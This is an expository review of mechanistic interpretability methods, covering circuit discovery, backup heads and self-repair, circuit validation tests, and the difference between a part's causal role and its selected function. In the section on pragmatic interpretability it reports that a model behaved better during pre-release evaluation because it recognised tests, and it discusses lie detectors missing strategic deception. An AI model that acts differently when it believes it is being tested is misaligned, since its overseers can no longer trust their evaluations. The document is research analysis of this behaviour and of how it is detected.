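Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied only the words. Each prompt contained five random words, a sixth word, ten distracting words and then the first five again. The model had to produce the sixth word, which an induction circuit can do for any words. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands in Pythia's training text, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition, with fresh prompts each time, on five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

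Two findings in the four larger models suggested that the circuits were specialised. Circuits for rare words had more edges, and two circuits for the same frequency band shared more edges than two circuits for different bands, though only slightly more. In the largest model, the Jaccard index averaged 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so repeating the search changed the circuit almost as much as changing the type of word.

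The circuits also worked on words they were not derived from. In the largest model, they averaged 88 per cent accuracy on their own condition and 86 per cent on the others. In that model, circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92.1 per cent on common words, but circuits for the two more common bands scored only 71.7 per cent on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this imbalance to circuit size, because the circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the imbalance was reversed in four of the five models.

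Edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered between 14 per cent (in the largest model) and 71 per cent (in the smallest) of the full circuit's accuracy. Including every edge that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the remaining gap in all models above 70 million parameters. Heads with the induction pattern were concentrated among the edges common to all five, as expected if every circuit was a version of the same copying mechanism.

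The researchers then took the edges common to all conditions and added edges they describe as specific to one band. This raised accuracy on other bands by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on the band the edges came from. These gains equal the whole difference in accuracy between the common edges and the full circuits, so the added edges may have included some that several bands share. The test is therefore better evidence that whole circuits transfer between bands than that edges unique to one band do.

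The way researchers score a circuit can hide how incomplete it is. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges carry clean activations. Source-level evaluation keeps all of a node's outgoing edges clean if at least one of them is in the circuit. If a head sends its output to 50 later nodes and ACDC selected two of those edges, source-level evaluation keeps all 50. For the edges common to all conditions, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher under source-level evaluation than under edge-level evaluation. In the largest model, it rose from about 12 per cent to about 97 per cent.

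### Could the test have found two mechanisms?

Failing to find specialisation means little if the method would have missed it, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt determined whether the network should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of these, removing the attention heads after the first layer harmed copying but not recall, while removing the neurons in the same layers harmed recall but not copying. The researchers ran the circuit search on those six.

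| | Words of different frequency | Two different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of circuits for the same condition | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Overlap of circuits for different conditions | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Gain on other conditions, relative to own | 0.81 to 0.97 | −0.06 |

The method clearly detects two mechanisms when they are this distinct. But the researchers had selected networks in which the mechanisms used separate components, and the differences in how a language model processes rare and common words might be subtler. ACDC also keeps or removes an edge at all text positions at once, and it cannot distinguish features inside a component. Two bands could use the same edge to carry different features.

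The original band also kept a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to replacing activations with those from corrupted prompts, because it disappeared when they set activations to zero. That evidence is weak, since setting activations to zero left the three largest models almost unable to do the task. When they used average activations instead, the advantage was larger in three of the five models, though not statistically significant in any. The models did clearly settle on their final prediction later for rare words, at 78 to 90 per cent of the way through the layers, compared with 61 to 72 per cent for common words.

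### Spandrels of the search

Bayat Makou and colleagues compare the edges specific to one band to Gould and Lewontin's spandrels. The comparison needs care because a spandrel is part of the building, whereas this specialisation exists only in the researchers' map of the network, as a byproduct of extraction rather than training. ACDC had to keep one of several workable routes, and small differences between prompts changed which one it kept. Between 87 and 93 per cent of the edges specific to one band appeared in only one of the three searches.

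The apparent specialisation is therefore an artefact of the method, even if the edges carry useful signals. Researchers can reduce the problem by repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select. They should also test each circuit on the conditions it was not found in before claiming that it is specialised.

### Conflicting explanations that all pass

Searching every possible circuit does not remove the ambiguity. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks with few enough candidate circuits to check them all. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that each computed XOR correctly on their own. They then looked for ways to match each circuit's neurons to logic gates, such as AND and OR, consistent with the activations.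 Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. They counted a match as perfect if the neurons responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm predicted. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches in the same network, some for each. These explanations conflict because they assign the network different steps or locate the same step in different neurons.

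Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Language models perform many more tasks than these networks and have much more spare capacity, so it is unclear which effect would dominate in them. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

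A circuit passes the test if it gives the right answers with the rest of the network removed, even if the full network does not rely on it. A stricter test would rule out some of the 85 circuits. But if a neuron is an AND gate in one valid explanation and an OR gate in another, a researcher cannot yet ask why training produced the AND gate.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid part of the problem by testing whether two models work in the same way without describing how they work. They make variants of each model by altering components that seem irrelevant to a behaviour, then check whether the variants' activations distinguish the two models. On a task of choosing between two names, agreement averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the families. However, the method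 relies on similarity between representations, and Lampinen and colleagues found that this similarity can mostly reflect a network's easiest features.

### Backup heads

The names task is also where researchers first described self-repair, in which other components compensate when one is ablated. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary" as the completion of the sentence about John, Mary and the drink. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from it, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers ablated the name movers, other heads that normally did little of this copying took it over. The researchers called these heads backup name movers.

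Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how well the backups work. The intact model scored the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing the three name movers lowered this margin only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each alone. When the researchers removed the name movers and held the backups at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the change in the backups' outputs does some of the repair.

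A silent backup looks just like an irrelevant head as long as the main heads are working. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each head in the intact model and again after removing the name movers, then rank the heads by how much the effect of ablation grows. This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads, which damaged the model by a similar amount, did not reveal the backups.

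### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, and replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer.

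Late layers of neurons, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less when an attention layer that supported that answer was missing. Together with the change described above, this restored about 70 per cent of the lost score in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. Towards the end of the model, nearly all of the compensation came from the neurons.

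Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that self-repair occurs on ordinary text, not only on special prompts. They ablated individual heads in models of several sizes and families, concentrating on the 2 per cent of tokens where each head contributed most. The rest of the model compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, but never perfectly.

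### Repair by normalization

Rushing and Nanda attribute some of this repair to the normalization just before the output, which divides the residual stream by its length. Suppose a head adds 5 in the direction of the right answer and 2 in a perpendicular direction, while everything else adds 3 and 4. The total is (8, 6) and its length is 10, so the answer's normalized score is 0.8. Without the head, the total is (3, 4), the length is 5 and the score is 0.6. If the divisor had stayed at 10, the score would have fallen to 0.3, so normalization undoes 60 per cent of the damage even though no other component has changed. One head usually makes up much less of the stream, so the real effect is smaller.

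How much normalization contributes depends on the experiment. When Gong and colleagues kept the divisors at their normal values, the backup heads still showed about 80 per cent of the growth in their ablation effect. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) put the share due to normalization at no more than 4.5 per cent in the cases they checked. But they swapped a signal for its opposite instead of deleting it, which doesn't necessarily shorten the stream, so their figure is weak evidence about deletion.

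The part of self-repair that comes from normalization is clearly a byproduct. Normalization rescales whatever is in the residual stream, and would do so even if the rest of the network had never learned to compensate for anything.

### A reaction or a counterweight?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the parts that compensate for damage are doing what they always do, although the word "repair" suggests that a component detects the damage and responds. The difference is easiest to see in three tiny systems, where a is 1 unless a researcher removes it.

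| System | Normal output | Without a | Without b | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant: b = 1, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup: b = ReLU(1 − a), y = a + b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Counterweight: b = −0.7a, y = a + b | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first two systems give identical results under every ablation and differ only in whether b is active in the intact network. In the third, a adds 1 to the output, but removing a lowers the output by only 0.3, because b stops subtracting 0.7. A researcher could describe this as 70 per cent repair, even though b follows the same rule throughout. Removing both parts also lowers the output by more than the sum of the separate effects, so a result like the factor of 1.9 for the name movers doesn't distinguish a backup from a counterweight.

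To tell these possibilities apart, Ahmad and colleagues varied a signal gradually. They asked four language models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. They then moved these neurons between their value for a true statement and their value for a matching false one. If λ is 1 at the normal value, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite value, a counterweight's contribution should follow a straight line:

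E = c + γλ

Here c is constant and γ is negative, so the contribution rises as the signal weakens. If a backup switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then rise.

Of the 81 later parts tested, 68 responded reliably to the change, 52 as counterweights and 16 by reinforcing the signal. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at two intermediate values fairly well, explaining 65 to 91 per cent of the variation. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested in the names task followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights. The main experiments used only one task, and a good linear fit doesn't rule out every other smooth curve. But the results make a sudden switch unlikely for most of these parts.

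The method also shows a problem with ablation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 for true statements and 0 for false ones. Setting it to zero on a true statement marks the statement as false rather than removing the information, and the response may be larger than it would be if the information were missing.

### Did training favour compensation?

Ordinary training does little to directly encourage backups. The loss measures the network's performance with all its parts working, so gradient descent doesn't favor weights that would help the network withstand an ablation. In the backup system in the table, b is inactive whenever a is 1, and the weights that feed b would receive no gradient. McGrath and colleagues remark that such a backup looks like a waste of parameters.

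Self-repair doesn't require dropout, since the 7-billion-parameter model was trained without any form of it. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as the cause in GPT-2, because it silences parts at random during training and so favors networks that can do without them. Dropout may still have had an effect there. Comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without it would be a better test.

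McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that gradient descent may occasionally break parts of the network, which would act as a natural form of dropout. Self-repair would then have a selected function during training, even if it has no use afterwards. Heads do change roles during training, as some of Pythia's induction heads did, but training would not necessarily favor a backup if the change were gradual.

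The evidence better supports the view that much of the compensation comes from mechanisms with other uses. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied two heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the score of words the model already predicts. When the name movers are removed, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so these heads have less to suppress. They account for 39 per cent of the self-repair in the names task.

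Suppression can lower the loss in an intact network. Suppose only two names are possible and the model's favourite is right 90 per cent of the time. If the model always gives the favourite a probability of 0.99, its average loss is

−0.9 ln 0.99 − 0.1 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.47

If suppression reduces that probability to 0.9, the average loss falls to about 0.33. Wang and colleagues had already speculated that such heads help the model hedge. If so, suppression has a selected function, and the repair is a side effect that appears when a researcher removes what the heads suppress.

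In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a broader version of this pattern. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to write partly the opposite of what the previous layer had just written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The next layer opposed a layer's contribution more when the researchers doubled it, and often wrote some of it back in when they removed it. Compensation for ablation could therefore result from a correction that layers make all the time, even when nothing is ablated.

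This correction is learned. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5 per cent of the way through training, had appeared by 21 per cent and kept growing despite weight decay. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that earlier layers add several candidate features and later layers remove the wrong ones, but they haven't tested this. They propose changing the architecture to reduce the correction. If that lowered the loss, the correction would look like a consequence of the old design rather than the most efficient way to do the task. The correction can't explain every case of self-repair, because GPT-2 has backup heads but not this pattern between layers.

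The backup heads remain the hardest case because McDougall and colleagues found that they work differently from the suppressing heads. The backup heads may be ordinary name movers for other kinds of sentence. The main name movers must sometimes fail on natural text, and a head that helped then would receive a gradient without any ablation. Researchers could test this by ablating the backup heads on sentences where the main name movers are weak. If the loss rose, the backup heads would have a use in the intact network, and tracking them across checkpoints could show whether that use came before their backup behavior.

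## How current validation practice compares with these criteria

Researchers usually validate a claim about part of a network by removing the part, isolating it or swapping its activations, and checking the output. These methods all test causal-role function in the finished network. The usual standards rarely require evidence of selected function, such as checkpoints saved during training or training runs without the part. For the largest models, hardly anyone outside the developer could provide that evidence.

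### Faithfulness, necessity and sufficiency

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces what the full model does on a task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this behavioural faithfulness in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and contrast it with explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate steps of an explanation to match the model's activations at each layer. Suppose a network doubles a number by adding it to itself. The explanation that it multiplies by two predicts every output correctly but misdescribes the intermediate step.

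The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* turns necessity and sufficiency into numbers. If M is the average score on a behaviour and S is a set of components, then

necessity = 1 − M(S ablated) / M(full model)

sufficiency = M(only S active) / M(full model)

Necessity and sufficiency scores are easy to compute but can be hard to interpret. When either of two heads can produce the output alone, each has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1, and only the pair has a necessity of 1. When one part adds 1 to the output and another subtracts 0.7, the normal output is 0.3, so the first part has a sufficiency of 3.3 and the second has a necessity of −2.3. Guessing also distorts the scores. If a model always answers a two-option question correctly but can only guess after an ablation, the ablated part has a necessity of 0.5, even though the model has lost the ability completely.

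The survey's full framework also covers how much of a behaviour an explanation accounts for, how stable the findings are, and whether the explanation helps people predict the model. It lists consistency across checkpoints as a sign of stability. But for a researcher who wants to know why a part exists, a change between checkpoints can be the most useful finding, because it may reveal a vestige. The framework includes no measure of selected function, and the survey acknowledges that even its existing tests may require too many resources for large-scale studies.

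Necessity also depends on what the researcher holds fixed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) treats necessity as a counterfactual claim about what the model would have done on the same input without the part. Researchers can rerun the network on that input, but they still have to decide how the other components may respond. For example, removing GPT-2's name movers did about three times as much damage when researchers held the backup heads at their normal outputs as when the backups were free to react. Both results are correct, but only the second includes the backups' response to the removal.

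In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half of the claims could be read as saying more than the evidence supported. For instance, a paper might report a successful probe in words that imply the model uses the information it detects. The count is rough because it depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

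One framework sorts claims by whether they concern correlations, the effects of interventions, or counterfactuals about a single case. It starts from a trained model, but a claim about a part's selected function could fit the scheme if the intervention were on training, for example by asking what loss the network would have reached if the part had never formed.

### Statistical tests of six circuits

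*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether six published circuits have the properties that researchers expect of a circuit. Two were synthetic, meaning researchers had compiled a known program into a transformer's weights and so knew the correct circuit. The other four came from trained models: the induction circuit; GPT-2 Small's circuit for the names task; GPT-2 Small's circuit for completing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year; and a small transformer's circuit for filling in variable names in the documentation of Python functions.

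There were three strict tests:

1. Equivalence: the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half of the prompts, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points either way.
2. Independence: once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
3. Minimality: every connection should matter. For comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing a connection from one of them, 1,000 or 10,000 times per circuit. A connection in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it clearly fails to have a larger effect than 90 per cent of these random removals.

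| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Names task | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two GPT-2 circuits that failed still reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. They were also larger than necessary, since Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the later-years circuit, and about a fifth from the names circuit, without making either less faithful.

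The equivalence test measures how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much, so a circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores far above it on half of the prompts and far below it on the rest passes. A circuit passes if the test detects no fault, but Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests would miss a real one.

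The effect of removing a circuit also depended on the ablation method. When the researchers replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, overwriting all of GPT-2 did less damage than overwriting only the names circuit or the later-years circuit. This didn't happen when they set activations to zero.

Minimality resembles Williams's criterion of economy, but it applies to the researchers' diagram of the network. An unnecessary connection in the diagram is the researchers' mistake, and is weak evidence about whether the network itself is economical.

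### Testing a stated algorithm

Causal abstraction is stricter. Researchers state an algorithm, match its variables to parts of the network, and predict the exact result of an intervention. Suppose they think a network adds three numbers by adding the first two, then adding the third. Given 4, 5 and 6, the intermediate sum is 9. If they copy the activations that supposedly hold this sum into a run on 1, 2 and 3, the network should answer 12 instead of 6. A part that affects addition but doesn't hold the intermediate sum would be unlikely to pass this test.

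This comes closer to explanatory faithfulness than ablation does, but an explanation that passes may not be the only one. Méloux and colleagues found perfect matches for two different algorithms in one tiny network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every model has a single ideal explanation in terms of its internal structure. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* questions whether there is one true way to divide a network into parts, and recommends judging each division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. The second view fits the evidence from small networks better. It also means that a claim about why training produced "this part" depends on how the researcher chose to divide the network.

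Benchmarks apply such interventions to standard tasks. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of 2025, scores methods for finding circuits and methods for finding causal variables. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers previously had no common way to compare either kind of method. A high MIB score is evidence that a method tends to find parts with a causal role, but each new finding still needs its own test. AxBench compares ways of steering a language model, and the same paper reports that prompting and fine-tuning often outperform interpretability methods there. This result is about usefulness, since a feature can be real and still be a poor means of control.

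### The tests side by side

The table includes the tests researchers used in the cases described earlier. "No" marks the tests that nobody can run on a frontier model with only its final weights.

| Test | What it can show | How it can mislead | Cost | Are final weights enough? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with a control task | The activations contain some information | The network may not use it | Low | Yes | Phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer barely affect its predictions |
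| Ablation or patching | A part has a causal role on the inputs tested | Other parts may compensate | Low for each part | Yes | Backup heads hid the importance of GPT-2's name movers |
| Statistical tests of a circuit | The circuit beats random ones or has no spare connections | Results depend on the ablation method | Up to thousands of ablations | Yes | The induction circuit passed two strict tests out of three |
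| Causal abstraction | A part behaves like a step in a stated algorithm | Several algorithms may fit | Moderate | Yes | One small network matched two algorithms perfectly |
| Same analysis on random weights | Whether a finding requires training | Training has side effects too | About the same as the original analysis | Yes, with newly drawn weights | Autoencoders found nameable latents in random networks |
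| Pruning during further training | Which parts training keeps | Other parts may take over the work | Some extra training | Yes, with suitable data | Syntactic heads were among the last left in a translation model |
| Tracking across checkpoints | When a part formed and whether its effect changed | Timing doesn't establish the cause | One analysis per checkpoint | No | Some of Pythia's early induction heads stopped affecting induction |
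| Training from other seeds | Whether a part depends on the starting weights | Networks with the same design can share a byproduct | Several training runs | No | BERTs with better syntactic heads were no better at grammar |
| Suppression during training | Whether the network learns as well without the part | The penalty may damage something else | At least one training run | No | BERT's grammar suffered, but many image classifiers did well with less selectivity |
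| Removing the reward for a behaviour | Whether that reward produced the part | The new loss may punish the behaviour | Two or more training runs | No | Few strong induction heads formed |
| Changing the architecture | Whether the part depends on the design | The new design may have other effects | One training run per design | No | Gates removed most attention sinks at little cost |

The tests marked "No" bear most directly on selected function. With only the final weights, a researcher can rule out some artefacts and establish a causal role, but can only guess at the part's history. Continuing to train the model helps a little because it shows what training maintains now, though not what it originally favoured. Outsiders often have even less evidence, because most interpretability methods require the weights and activations, and the developers of many frontier models release neither.

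### The case for studying training

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a science of AI must explain why models develop their behaviour. An account of training applies to every model that the process produces, unlike a description of one finished set of weights. Such an account should also yield predictions. The paper gives the example of Darwin, who saw an orchid with a nectar tube almost 30 centimetres long and predicted a moth that could reach the bottom. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. A developer who knew why a harmful structure forms could predict it and change the training before it formed.

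The alternative is to patch finished models. When the image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but left the bias in the model.

Biderman and colleagues' examples from interpretability are less clear-cut than they suggest. They write that class-selective neurons damage performance and are a vestige of early training, but only some networks improved when researchers suppressed selectivity, and the last layers still depend on it. They also present the link between induction heads and in-context learning as a success story, but a model trained without any reward for copying could still learn from examples in its prompt. Still, researchers needed training experiments to find the limits of both claims, which supports Biderman and colleagues' main argument.

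The most obvious objection is that researchers rarely have the checkpoints they need, and developers have to make decisions about models that already exist. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term fixes are often necessary and want research on training to supplement them. They can point to work on filtering training data, which can keep a model from learning hazardous information and make that information much harder to add later. This is a good argument for intervening during training, but filtering doesn't require knowing why any particular feature or circuit formed.

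A general theory of training might not explain that either. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a "learning mechanics" that would relate to interpretability as physics relates to biology. The work they review mostly describes coarse statistics of a network. Just as physics limits what bodies can do without explaining why anteaters have long tongues, such a theory could predict a model's loss without explaining why the model has a certain attention head.

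### When causal role is enough

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability should be judged by what it achieves. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent, largely because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, understood little of the mechanism behind it, and did not need to know why training had produced that direction.

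The team at Google DeepMind reached this view partly because its results with sparse autoencoders were disappointing. It spent much of 2024 improving them by measures such as reconstruction error, and says it learned much more once it tried them on concrete tasks. For example, it expected probes built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team now recommends choosing a proxy task, meaning a test on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger goal, and starting with the simplest method that might work. Orgad and colleagues make a similar proposal, though they also defend exploratory research. They want researchers to compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives such as prompting, and argue that practical tests also help to expose artefacts.

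Success on a proxy task can still mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly states that it should lie. It would do well on a benchmark full of such statements but miss strategic deception. Joshi and colleagues argue that a proxy result can support wider conclusions only if it rules out other internal explanations that would do equally well on the proxy but fail elsewhere. The steering result does not meet this requirement, because subtracting a vector might make a model misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests. Google DeepMind acknowledges that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty.

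The evidence a developer needs depends on the use. A monitor can rely on a direction that only correlates with deception, for as long as the correlation lasts. Editing requires a direction with a causal role, because changing an unused one has no effect. The pragmatic position seems right for both uses when the model's weights will not change.

Whether training selected a feature for its function matters more when training continues, because leftover features are less likely to persist than those the objective maintains. A developer could instead repeat the causal tests after every round of training, which would often take less work than investigating where a feature came from. Repeating the tests works for a known behaviour with a reliable test, but it doesn't predict what the next training run will produce.

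### Rules for inferring a role

Philosophers and methodologists make a different complaint, that researchers lack agreed rules for inferring function from evidence. "Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy" gives an example of philosophical criticism improving experiments, though it doesn't supply such rules. Early studies found that probes could predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and some described this as finding the model's beliefs. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that the probes generalised badly, and that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it. Marks and Tegmark then built better datasets and tested by intervention whether the directions that probes find in the activations affected the model's answers.

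Hu and colleagues go further and propose that researchers ask, in sequence, whether they are studying the right kind of object, whether the network uses the information, what operation the part performs, how the parts depend on one another, and what stays the same across seeds, tasks and models. Researchers should also ask at every stage how far the answer depends on the measurement method.

An experiment on mice shows why dependencies between parts need their own tests. While a mouse prepares to move, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex are active. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the time the mouse had to move. This showed that either side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side would not have established this. The same design needs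 care in a language model, where a part that normally counteracts another can give the same result as a backup.

None of these questions is directly about origin. The search for what stays the same across seeds comes closest, but such similarities, like convergence in biology, may only reflect a shared design. The proposals by Hu and colleagues and by Joshi and colleagues would therefore make claims about causal role more reliable without settling whether a part has a selected function. To address that question too, a researcher who claims that training favoured a part would only need to say which aspect of the training objective it served and what should happen to the part if that benefit disappeared. Şahin and colleagues tested essentially this prediction for induction heads.

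### A claim about Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2026 Gurnee and colleagues presented the Jacobian lens, a method that assigns functions to directions inside a language model, and applied it to Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to "Understanding AI from the Inside", the method gives every token its own direction at each layer. The activation along that direction measures how strongly the model's current state promotes the token in its output, immediately or later in the text.

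The directions come from the average effect of a small change:

J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at the chosen layer)

The average covers many prompts and both the current and later positions. Multiplying J by the model's output weights gives an effect on each token's score. If raising an activation by 0.1 typically raises the later score for "Paris" by 0.4, the slope is 4, so an activation of 0.3 counts as 1.2 in favour of "Paris" (before a normalization step).

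The slope is better evidence of a causal role than a probe provides because it measures an effect, but it is the effect of a very small change, averaged over many contexts. If a direction raised the score for "Paris" in half of the contexts and lowered it equally in the other half, the average would be zero even though the direction had an effect in every context. A direction that usually raises the score for "Paris" may also do nothing on a particular prompt. Before claiming that the model used the idea of Paris to reach its answer to a prompt, a researcher therefore has to change the activation on that prompt and see whether the answer changes.

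The directions also work as steering vectors, which can push the model's behaviour towards or away from a concept. This is evidence that they are sufficient to influence behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on them or that each one represents a single concept. The labels are also ambiguous, since a reading of "photo" could refer to photographs or be the first piece of "photoperiodism". In Sonnet 4.5, the readings are most informative between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the layers. Earlier readings are noisy, and later ones mostly reflect the output.

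An untrained network has slopes too, so a comparison with random weights is as relevant here as it is for sparse autoencoders.

The slopes and the steering support a claim such as "in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, this direction tends to promote this word, and adding it shifts the model's behaviour towards the concept". The survey's description of the lens as aiming to answer what the model is "internally computing" is stronger, and would need interventions on the prompts in question. Neither the slopes nor the steering is evidence about why the directions exist. The training objective may have favoured a store of words ready for the model to use, or the directions may be a side effect of learning to predict text many tokens ahead. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need earlier checkpoints of Sonnet 4.5, or smaller models trained with and without a benefit from having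 such a store.
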